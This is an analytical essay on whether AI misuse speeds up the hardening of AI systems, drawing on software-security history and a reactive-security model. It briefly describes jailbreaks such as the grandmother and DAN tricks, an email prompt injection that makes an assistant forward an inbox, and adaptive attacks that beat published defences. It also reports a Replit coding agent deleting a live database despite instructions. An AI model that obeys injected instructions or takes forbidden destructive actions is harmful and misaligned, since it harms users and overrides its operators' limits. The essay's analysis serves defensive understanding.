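# Does malicious use of AI make AI systems more robust and reliable?

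## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, computer code and other output in response to written requests. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to them as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as booking travel or editing a company's software. Some customers use them to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems for monitoring dissidents and a network of fake dating apps that defrauded users. Anthropic says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards, and OpenAI has made similar statements for years.

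Such statements reflect a broader claim that malicious use makes AI systems harder to abuse, and does so sooner than ordinary testing would. The argument is that attackers try things that no tester thought of, and that an attack that works has found a real weakness, whatever the developer believed about its safeguards. The harm then gives the developer a reason to fix it.

OpenAI's early experience makes this plausible. In 2020 the company began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, one of the first widely used language models, and it prepared mainly for political disinformation. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it later stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the roleplay of racist fantasies. A larger testing programme might also have turned up the medical spam,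 but nobody tried one.

### The terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write love letters to two hundred lonely strangers. Each letter may look innocent, so the fraudster may not need to bypass any safeguards. When he does, he usually uses a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) describes a well-known jailbreak in which a user asked the model to play a grandmother telling a story about how to make methamphetamine. The model often supplied the information its developers had tried to restrict.

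The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant forwards it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

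Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended while someone tries to make it fail. A bank's chatbot is robust if it still withholds other customers' balances after an attacker has asked for them in fifty different ways. Reliability is how dependably a system works for ordinary users, with no attacker present. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that understands "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". For them, a reliable agent gives the same result on repeated runs, copes with harmless changes in wording or surroundings, signals when it is likely to fail, and does little damage when it fails. They leave out deliberate attacks and use "robustness" to mean coping with harmless changes rather than resisting an attacker. A system can resist attackers without being reliable. For example,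 a chatbot that refuses every request is very hard to abuse but useless.

Containment means limiting what a system can reach or change, even when an attacker has fooled the model. For example, an assistant might be able to prepare a bank transfer but not send it until the owner confirms on another device. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case without an attacker, in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Those instructions were not containment because the assistant could still delete the database, which a login without delete permission would have prevented.

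Hardening is any change that makes a system more difficult to abuse or limits the damage when abuse succeeds. A patch is a type of hardening that removes one known weakness from a system already in use.

### Information, motive and the market

Abuse could improve AI systems in three ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Malicious use can reveal a weakness that nobody at the developer knew about. The main alternative way to find such weaknesses is red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

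Malicious use can motivate a developer to fix a weakness it already knew about or could easily have found. In these cases, the developer acts only once the harm has become expensive or embarrassing. If a criminal exploits a weakness that testers reported six months earlier, the developer learns nothing technical from the attack but may still repair the weakness because of it.

Abuse can also push weak products off the market, if customers desert them or governments step in. That would raise the average strength of the products on sale without improving any single system. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* recounts how the US government shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. But the trigger was an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of cyberattack tasks, not damage that criminals had done with the model, and access returned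 within weeks. Large differences between products also remained in July 2026, when the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold, and attackers can choose whichever model is cheapest to jailbreak.

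### Five steps that must all succeed

For an attack to leave a system stronger, someone must notice it, find its cause and make a fix. The fix must then stop related attacks as well as the original one, and it must reach the systems that people are using. If each of these five steps succeeded four times in five, only about a third of attacks would lead to a useful repair (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The procedure on Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page is similar. Its steps are detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share. "Disrupt" means banning the accounts involved, which ends one operation but leaves the weakness in place. Hardening starts only when staff use their findings to change policies, the product, or safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful.

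An attack can be hard to detect. Each of the love letters above would pass most checks on its own, and only the pattern across two hundred of them looks like fraud.

Finding the cause of an incident means choosing among several explanations: the model should have refused, the classifier should have caught the request, or an account check should have kept a banned customer out. OpenAI based one of its GPT-3 safeguards on the wrong diagnosis. It capped the length of the model's output because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading texts. A pilot study later showed that such limits had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. Because the correction came from a study OpenAI had planned, the case is weak evidence that attackers taught it the lesson.

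Sometimes no clean fix exists. As long as a model receives data and instructions through the same channel, a developer can train it to ignore suspicious instructions in an email but cannot simply switch off its ability to follow them. Automating this step is also dangerous, because a system that learns directly from its users learns from the attackers among them. NIST cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that updated itself from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users corrupted it in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail service to try to train its spam filter to let their later messages through. In both cases attackers targeted the learning process, and more abuse made the system worse.

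A fix that stops only the original attack does little to make a system more robust. After the grandmother story, users tried a persona they called "DAN", for "Do Anything Now", and online communities shared many similar tricks. OpenAI patched many of them, as AI Frontiers describes, but new variants kept appearing. Models did become much harder to break over the years, so the patches and the broader defences together had some effect, but we can't tell from a list of blocked tricks how much of that gain came from the patches.

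Finally, the fix has to reach the systems people are using. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, notes that developers cannot patch jailbreaks in open-weight models, and that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and disable any added monitoring. Lessons from the abuse of an open-weight model can therefore benefit only later models.

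### Faster than what?

Testing the claim that abuse accelerates hardening requires comparing what happened after criminals attacked with what would have happened without any abuse, if the developer had put the same time and money into testing. Only the first can be observed. Suppose a year of attacks leads a company to repair forty weaknesses. If its testers would have found thirty-five of those within the year anyway, abuse contributed five. Its net contribution is even smaller if the incidents pulled staff away from tests that would have exposed other weaknesses.

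Counting patches is no substitute for this comparison, because security depends on the weaknesses that remain, and the count leaves those out. The count rises when a developer gets better at repairs, but also when attackers become more active, a product gains new features with new flaws, or monitoring improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) faces the same difficulty with counts of attacks, since a rise in observed cyberattacks could reflect help from AI or only better detection.

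The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across a wide range of harmful requests. In these tests, which concerned biological misuse, an expert jailbroke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than 7 hours and a new method for the later one. The institute attributes progress in this area to extra layers of safeguards and more effort at finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. Much of that investment seems to have been precautionary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from fear of an attack and from people paid to look for weaknesses. This is a poor guide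 to what happens with fraud, where the stakes of any single case are far lower and a developer may well wait for complaints.

### What to measure

The most direct test of a fix is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the forbidden result. It is informative only when the attacks are new. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences against prompt injection, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team assumed an attacker with ample computing power and tested each defence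 on its own, so the results do not describe a commercial product with several layers of protection, but they are a good reason to disregard any safeguard's score against old attacks.

The money and time an attacker needs to break a system are a less strict measure of robustness, and probably a more useful one, because the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. The effort required depends on the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's testing, Xander Davies put it at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. These figures cover only the effort of finding a jailbreak. Once someone posts a working one online, others can use it with almost no effort until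 the developer fixes it, so the measure should also include how quickly developers fix jailbreaks.

A fall in the attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would turn away ten thousand of them. An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers resisted thousands of hours of attack, but AI Frontiers reports that it also refused many legitimate requests and needed about 20% more computing power, problems that later versions reduced considerably. In computer security, over-blocking can even help attackers, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers and are refused too.

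The remaining measurement is the harm done, such as money stolen, systems broken into and people tracked. It matters most but has the poorest records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the varied ways AI is actually used. Harm can also shift from one model to another. If a fraudster blocked by one model's stronger filter switches to a competitor's model with a weaker one, the first developer's figures improve while the victims lose as much as before.

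What the developers learn does not compensate those victims. Someone who lost her savings through a fake dating app gets nothing back when a classifier blocks the next one. For abuse to be a net benefit, its lessons would have to prevent more harm than the abuse caused, not counting harm that testing would have prevented anyway. Abuse could speed up hardening a good deal and still fall far short of that.

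## What decades of attacks did for ordinary software

People were attacking ordinary software long before language models existed, so it offers a longer record of how attacks affect the systems they hit. A few attacks clearly changed how the industry worked. But the gains look slower when measured over many years and thousands of flaws, and it is often unclear how much the attackers contributed to them.

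### The Morris worm and CERT

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student at Cornell University released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The Internet then connected some 60,000 machines, mostly in universities and research laboratories. GAO (1989), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, gives the usual figure of 6,000 infected computers but explains that the evidence for it is weak. Someone had estimated that a tenth of the machines at MIT were infected and applied that rate to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked around put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. The worm destroyed no files, but it copied itself so often that machines slowed to a stop.

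The Morris worm got in through guessed passwords and through flaws in two common programs. One of the programs, fingerd, which answered queries about a computer's users, had a buffer overflow, a mistake programmers still make. Fingerd set aside a fixed amount of memory for each query and never checked whether the query fitted. A longer query spilled into the neighbouring memory, where it could overwrite the record of what the program was to do next and make the machine run the attacker's code.

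Nobody was in charge of the response. Many sites disconnected from the network, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from the people distributing fixes. According to Communications of the ACM, a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Two scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended up coordinating the repairs. Six days after the outbreak they proposed a permanent team, and on 14 November the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, opened at Carnegie Mellon University. It became the model for some 300 similar teams around the world.

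This is about as clear a case as the history offers of an attack leading to better defenses. The attack exposed a gap that no test of a single program would have found, and an institution to address it existed twelve days later. The software itself was fixed less reliably. The University of California, Berkeley, which distributed its own version of the Unix operating system, posted fixes within two days, but more than a month later several commercial vendors had reportedly still not supplied theirs. In November and December, intruders also broke into the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and the Mitre Corporation through a different flaw, which Berkeley had patched in October. GAO found that Mitre's staff had installed the patch on many computers but missed the one the intruders reached, and that Livermore was still waiting for one of its vendors to produce a patch.

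### The Windows worms

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread rapidly through machines running Microsoft's software. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), a member of Microsoft's security response team recalls that the worms pushed the team to breaking point, and that the company was giving security far too little money and priority for the threats it faced.

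On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent every employee a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. He told staff to choose security whenever they had to choose between adding a feature and resolving a security problem. He argued mainly on commercial grounds that customers would not adopt .NET, the company's new platform, unless they trusted it. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) attributes the memo to Code Red, Nimda and an earlier email worm, "I Love You". Companies tend to present their own history favorably, but the response team's account also supports this explanation, and Gates cites the previous year's viruses in the memo.

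*Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reports that more than 8,500 engineers stopped their normal work for two months to search millions of lines of Windows code for flaws, and that the push had cost over $100 million by July.

The review did not stop the worms. Slammer spread in January 2003 and Blaster that August, and the flaw Blaster used was present even in Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had released after the review. But Microsoft had patched that flaw in mid-July, about four weeks before Blaster appeared, as Bekker (2003) reported in *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*. It had patched Slammer's flaw six months before that worm appeared, and Code Red's one month before. Microsoft's engineers therefore learned almost nothing new from the worms about flaws in the code, but they could no longer ignore that huge numbers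 of customers had not installed the patches.

Those customers already had one remedy on their machines. Windows XP came with a firewall, which blocks unrequested connections from the network, but Microsoft shipped it switched off. Within days of Blaster's appearance, the company decided to ship new copies with it switched on. The same month it postponed Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP due in 2003, and the version it eventually released was almost entirely about security, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Roll Out XP SP2 in August*. In *Programming Windows*, an interview recorded in December 2004, a member of the team says the update began with Slammer and Blaster, when more exploits were still to come.

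Microsoft sent the finished Windows XP SP2 update to computer makers on 6 August 2004, a year after Blaster and three years after Code Red (Microsoft, 2004). Besides the firewall, it added a single screen showing the state of a machine's defences. eWeek's *Microsoft Releases Security-Focused Windows XP SP2 Update* also describes protection against buffer overflows, developed with the chip makers Intel and AMD. With this protection, the processor would not run instructions from memory meant to hold only data.

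Worms of this kind became rarer on Windows afterwards, though Conficker still infected millions of machines from late 2008. Service Pack 2 must explain some of the decline, but another reason is probably that criminals found they could make more money by quietly controlling computers than by crashing them.

### Do programs run out of flaws?

A few famous cases can't show whether attacks generally make software safer, because people rarely write histories of attacks that changed nothing. If finding and patching flaws makes a program safer, a version that stays in use should gradually have fewer flaws left, and people should find fewer each year.

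In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for that decline and could not find it. He used a US government database of known flaws and assumed each flaw entered the code when the earliest affected version was released. He followed four programs from their release: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a statistically clear fall in the number of flaws found per quarter. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only the 1999 group showed one. Pooling all 1,391 datable flaws produced a decline, but he knew the method exaggerated it, and even at that exaggerated rate people took roughly three years to find half of the flaws.

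Rescorla concluded that publishing a flaw along with its patch may do more harm than good, because it sets off attacks on everyone who has not yet installed the patch. Publication is worthwhile only if criminals would otherwise have found the flaw themselves, and they are unlikely to find that particular one if so many flaws remain that the pool hardly shrinks. If the chance were one in ten, the damage criminals could do while they alone knew of the flaw would have to be more than nine times the damage that follows publication. Rescorla thought this implausible, since secret exploits tend to leak. He also acknowledged the limits of his data, and failing to detect a decline in noisy records is weak evidence that there was none.

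Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, did find a decline in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are unusually devoted to security. *Milk or Wine*, a later study by Ozment and Schechter with a larger data set, found that the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. The two examined the source code of fifteen versions released over seven and a half years and worked out by hand when each of 140 vulnerabilities was introduced and fixed. Of these, 87 were already present in the first of the fifteen versions, from May 1998.

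Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A model fitted to the intervals between reports estimated that the rate fell from about one every 20 days to one every 42, and that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws. So the old code got safer, but finding half of its flaws took at least 2.6 years. The records don't show how hard people were looking, so fewer reports could mean fewer flaws or fewer people searching. On the other hand, the count misses improvements such as guards that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it.

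Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the web browser Firefox. They covered 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. The number of known flaws per line of code fell over time in both programs, but in newly written code it fluctuated without clear improvement. So two decades of patches had cleaned up old code, but programmers had not learned to write better code. Buffer overflows were still the most common type of flaw in Firefox.

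None of these studies compares the flaws criminals found with those researchers and developers found, so they test the value of finding and fixing flaws in general. Their best result also depends on the code staying largely unchanged. At the end of the first OpenBSD study, 61% of the code had not changed since 1998. An AI company that replaces its model every few months may benefit much less, since each new model can introduce new weaknesses.

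### Publicity as a substitute for crime

A common argument for publishing flaws is that embarrassment makes vendors work harder. Rescorla set it aside because he knew of no good data for it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues supplied some in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws that were already public and flaws that only the vendor had heard about. Publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that kept their code secret.

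This matters for comparing abuse with testing, because a flaw can be published without anyone being attacked. From 2000, CERT told vendors that it would generally publish a flaw 45 days after reporting it to them, whether or not they had a patch ready. Such a deadline puts some of the same pressure on a vendor as a worm does, and the person who reports the flaw can be a researcher.

In April 2014, for example, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts a large part of the world's web traffic. A tiny, underfunded team maintained it. Attackers exploited the flaw once it was public, but the disclosure had already caused alarm, which brought in money and developers. By the end of 2016 the project was making changes three times as often as before and had found and fixed 91 more vulnerabilities.

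Publicity does not lead all vendors to patch equally quickly. Lin, Hassan and Adams found that when a flaw affects several companies' products, the median gap between the first company's patch and the last one's is at least 35 days. During that gap, an attacker can study the first patch to learn how to attack the products that are still unpatched.

### One flaw or a whole class

Developers can often fix a buffer overflow by adding a single line that checks the length of the input. That line doesn't protect other programs, or other functions in the same program, where somebody forgot the same check. To eliminate buffer overflows altogether, developers have to change what makes the mistake possible, for example by using a programming language that checks every length automatically.

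Even the repair of a single flaw often fails. In *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation…so far* (2022), Maddie Stone of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, counted 18 zero-days that year up to mid-June. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a patch, yet at least nine of these were variants of flaws that vendors had patched before. For the full year, Google counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days. In some cases the vendor had blocked only the route that the known exploit took, so attackers reached the same underlying fault by another. In others a later change to the software had undone an old repair. The sample includes only attacks that somebody caught, and attackers may well favour variants, which are easier to find because attackers can learn from a patch where to look.

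The chip protection in Service Pack 2 improved on this. This single change made a large share of buffer overflows harder to exploit, whether known or unknown. Attackers eventually got around it by chaining together pieces of the program's own code, which the processor would still run.

Google addressed the cause of memory-safety flaws in Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones. In these flaws, which include buffer overflows, a program reads or writes memory that it should not. The languages C and C++ allow them, while Rust, Java and Kotlin largely prevent them. From about 2019, Google's engineers shifted new code to the safer languages and left most of the old code in place. Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in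 2024. The share dropped below 20% in 2025.

The number of memory-safety flaws fell along with their share, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not shrink merely because other flaws multiplied. The number fell because the flaws left in old code slowly ran out, much as in OpenBSD, and new code stopped adding to them. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Vander Stoep estimated that the density of memory-safety flaws in Android's Rust code was about a thousandth of that in its C and C++ code. Engineers also had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C and C++ changes. Rust therefore improved reliability as well as robustness, a gain that patching old flaws would not have delivered.

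Attackers deserve some of the credit for this, because their exploits kept memory safety on the agenda. But anyone who read about the Morris worm in 1988 could have learned about buffer overflows, and Android's engineers made the switch some thirty years later. Another thirty years of attacks on C programs would have taught them little. They were waiting for a language that was both safe and fast enough for an operating system, and for an employer willing to pay for the change.

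### From the patch to the user's machine

A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. For *Security holes... Who cares?* (2003), Eric Rescorla repeatedly checked a set of web servers after a serious flaw in OpenSSL was announced in July 2002. Two weeks after the announcement, more than two thirds of them were still vulnerable. In September a worm called Slapper began to exploit the flaw, and a second wave of administrators installed the fix. The attack prompted them to patch when the announcement had not, but by then the worm had already infected other machines.

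The pattern has persisted. In March 2017, Microsoft patched the flaw that the WannaCry worm would exploit. Two months later, the worm disrupted hospitals across Britain because many computers still lacked the patch.

There are good reasons to delay patching. The administrators whom GAO consulted after the Morris worm often managed their computers part-time, alongside their research, and some delayed updates because they can introduce new errors. One vendor needed about a dozen versions of each patch to cover all its machines, and distributing a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. Automatic updates have since removed much of this work for home computers and phones, but they help less with hospital equipment and factory machinery, whose owners cannot simply let it restart overnight.

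### When the fraud moves elsewhere

Chips fixed a weakness in payment cards, but the losses continued. The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip contains a secret key that it never transmits, and it uses the key to calculate a new code for each purchase, so a thief who records one code cannot use it for the next purchase.

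The United States moved to chip cards late. In October 2015 the card networks began to hold whichever side, shop or bank, had not adopted chips liable for counterfeit fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) shows that between 2015 and 2016, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. The chip does not protect online purchases, which rely on the numbers on the card. Britain had a similar experience a decade earlier, when annual losses from remote purchase fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008.

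Online shopping was growing quickly in both countries, so some of this fraud would have happened anyway, and without chips the total might have been even higher.

Defenders tend to keep old defences running after attackers have moved on to other methods. In *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms*, Katz and Livshits (2016) point out that it is hard to prove a defence is no longer needed, so overhead and false alarms accumulate. Using rules from Snort, a program that searches network traffic for known attacks, they simulated switching off rules that no longer caught anything and restoring them if the attack returned. This cut false alarms by about 20%, or 9.2 million over roughly nine years of traffic, but it also missed a moderate number of attacks.

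### The CAPTCHA bargain

One version of the argument that attacks improve technology is specifically about AI. A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to keep out automated programs, originally a line of distorted letters that people could read and computers could not. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, proposed building such tests on unsolved problems in AI. The test would keep programs out until somebody broke it, and breaking it would mean solving a problem that AI researchers care about. Even spammers could then advance AI research, much as attempts to break ciphers have improved methods for factoring large numbers.

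The bargain holds only if breaking the test requires solving the hard problem. The paper's definition of "hard" depends on AI researchers agreeing that no existing program can solve the problem, so a problem can suddenly stop counting as hard. The promised gain is also in what AI can do, and a program that can read distorted letters is no harder to abuse than one that can't.

In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, computer vision researchers at Berkeley, wrote a program that passed one widely used CAPTCHA 92% of the time and a harder one 33% of the time. They took up the challenge in the open, as the proposal had hoped. Many spammers instead paid people to solve CAPTCHAs, which was cheaper and did nothing to advance AI. By 2010 this cost about a dollar per thousand CAPTCHAs in low-wage countries, as Motoyama and colleagues found in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010).

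The decisive progress on distorted text came from a neural network that Goodfellow and colleagues at Google built to read house numbers in street photographs for the company's maps. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery* (2013), they report that it also solved the hardest text puzzles of reCAPTCHA, Google's own CAPTCHA service, with 99.8% accuracy. Google later switched to picture puzzles, which ask visitors to pick out traffic lights or buses, and in 2018 introduced a version that usually shows no puzzle and scores the visitor's behaviour instead. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner and colleagues solved every picture puzzle they tried by adapting a freely available image-recognition model.

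By then, the best programs could solve CAPTCHAs faster and more accurately than people. Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve CAPTCHAs for *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023). On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50 to 84% of the time, while the best published programs took less than a second and were almost always right.

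## When learning from attacks can match planning ahead

We can't tell from history what the defenders of ordinary software would have achieved by spending the same money before the attacks came. A mathematical model lets us make that comparison by giving a planner and a reactive defender the same budget and the same attacks. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) built such a model in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* and found that a defender who learns only from attacks can eventually do almost as well as one who knew everything from the start. An older argument by Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, is much less encouraging. The two analyses differ mainly in how much protection a defender gets from a single repair.

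### A map of attacks and a fixed budget

Barth and colleagues represent a system as a graph of points joined by arrows. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each arrow is a step the attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a path along these arrows. In a romance scam run through a chatbot, the steps might be opening accounts, getting the model to write the letters and collecting the victims' money.

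The attacker earns a reward for each state he reaches, and the payoff of an attack is the sum of those rewards. The defender has a fixed budget B to divide among the steps. If she spends d(e) on step e, the attacker pays d(e)/w(e) to take that step, where w(e) is its attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to blocking a hallway with bricks, since a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. For a whole attack a against a defence d:

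cost(a, d) = Σ d(e)/w(e), summed over the steps in the attack

return on attack = payoff(a) / cost(a, d)

A return of 2 means the attacker gets back twice what he spends. The defender can never close a step completely, so she can only lower the return until attackers give up or go elsewhere.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker can reach a company's database through its web server. He gains 1 by reaching the web server and another 9 by going on to the database. The web server has an attack surface of 1, and the database, which has a much simpler interface, has one of 1/9. With a budget of 2, the defender does best to spend 1 on each. Reaching the web server then costs the attacker 1, and going on to the database costs another 9 because its attack surface is smaller. His return is therefore 1 whether he stops at the web server or continues. If the defender instead spends everything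 on the web server, the attacker gains 10 at a cost of 2, and if she spends everything on the database, he gains 1 from the web server at no cost.

### Moving the budget to where attacks happen

The planner in the comparison knows every step and every reward but must choose one division of the budget and keep it. The reactive defender starts out knowing nothing. After each attack she sees which steps the attacker took and how large their attack surfaces are, but she never sees the rewards.

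She counts how many times attackers have used each step, n(e), and gives the step a weight of m raised to the power n(e)/w(e), where m is greater than 1. She then divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Each attack on a step therefore moves money to it from the other steps, and a step that nobody has attacked gets nothing.

Suppose there are two frauds, each a single step with an attack surface of 1. Fake invoices pay 3, fake product reviews pay 1, and the budget is 4. The planner spends 3 on invoices and 1 on reviews, which holds the return on both to 1. Any other split would raise the return on one of them above 1. The reactive defender uses m = 2, so she doubles a fraud's weight each time the attacker uses it. The attacker can see how she has divided the budget and always picks the fraud with the higher return.

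| Attack | Budget on invoices / reviews | Attacker picks | He pays | He gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | invoices | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 / 0 | reviews | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 / 2 | invoices | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.67 / 1.33 | invoices | 2.67 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.2 / 0.8 | reviews | 0.8 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.67 / 1.33 | invoices | 2.67 | 3 |

From the fourth attack on, the budget alternates between the same two splits. Each pair of attacks earns the attacker 4 and costs him about 3.47, a return of 1.15. The two free attacks at the start affect the average less and less. Over the first 103 attacks, including those two, his return is 1.18.

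The remaining gap exists because doubling makes the defender overshoot every time. Barth and colleagues avoid this by reducing m as attacks accumulate. With two known steps, their formula gives an m of about 1.36 after ten attacks, 1.12 after a hundred and 1.04 after a thousand. By the hundredth attack, spending on invoices would stay between roughly 2.9 and 3.1, close to the planner's 3.

They prove that with this rule the attacker's return is at most 1+ε times his return against the best fixed defence, for any ε above zero and any sequence of attacks, provided there are enough attacks. The number needed is of order 1/ε², so halving the gap takes about four times as many. (The paper's introduction mentions 1/ε, but the theorem itself has the square.)

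No reactive rule can do fundamentally better. If an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes, his past attacks don't help predict the next one. After T tosses, one route will typically be ahead by about √T by chance, and the best fixed defence in hindsight would have favoured that route. Its advantage per attack is about 1/√T, which drops below ε only when T exceeds about 1/ε².

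The guarantee also takes many attacks to become useful. For the two frauds above, the theorem's formula guarantees a return within 10% of the planner's only after about 28,000 attacks. The guarantee covers every possible sequence of attacks, so a defender will often reach that return sooner, but it is far too slow to help with a type of misuse that occurs five times a year.

A defender can also learn too fast. If she moved her whole budget to whichever fraud came last, the attacker could alternate between the two and always use the undefended one. *Morshed* (2020), a study of how people allocate security budgets, includes a similar attacker. He knows that the defender considers only the last N attacks, and he picks the path he used least in those attacks.

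### When the planner guesses wrong

The planner in the theorem has perfect information, which real planners lack. Barth and colleagues give an example with eight identical-looking routes, only one of which leads to anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which route is valuable has to spread the budget evenly, and the attacker's return is eight times what it would be if the whole budget protected that route. The reactive defender finds the valuable route by watching where the attacker goes.

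Planners can also misjudge what attackers want. In another example, a satellite office is worth 1 to the attacker and headquarters is worth 10, and the defender has a budget of 9. If she thinks the attacker cares about profit, she should spend it all on headquarters, which leaves him a profit of 1 at either place. But if he cares about return on what he spends, his return at the satellite office is infinite, because attacking it costs him nothing. The reactive rule works in both cases because it doesn't rely on an estimate of his motives.

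This model is the best theoretical support for the claim that defenders learn something from abuse. A tester can find five equally severe flaws without knowing which one criminals will exploit, and in the model defenders learn this from the attacks. OpenAI was in a similar position when it prepared for people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation and then found them using it for medical spam. But in the model, reacting is better than planning only when the planner has bad information. A planner with good information avoids the early attacks that a reactive defender suffers before responding.

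### Fraud and mass-casualty weapons

Barth and colleagues say their result requires that no single attack be catastrophic and that the defender be able to move her budget without penalty. They also assume that she observes every attack.

Much AI-assisted fraud comes fairly close to the conditions under which learning from attacks can match planning ahead. A large chatbot service faces a great many attempts, each with a limited loss, and its staff can move reviewers from one type of scam to another or change a safety classifier's threshold within days. But money already spent on training a model is harder to move, and a new product feature gives attackers new steps that have no defence at first.

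The assumption that developers observe attacks is weaker, because they miss some misuse. In the example above, a defender who never noticed the fake reviews would keep all 4 units on invoices and never defend reviews.

The first condition also concerns what the *defender* can survive. Barth and colleagues have in mind the theft of credit card numbers, which they call "regrettable but not business-ending". An AI company can survive nearly any fraud committed with its chatbot, since other people lose the money. In the model, the defender's learning raises the attacker's costs but doesn't change his payoffs, so victims are better off only if the higher costs make him stop. Barth and colleagues expect some discouraged attackers to choose another target.

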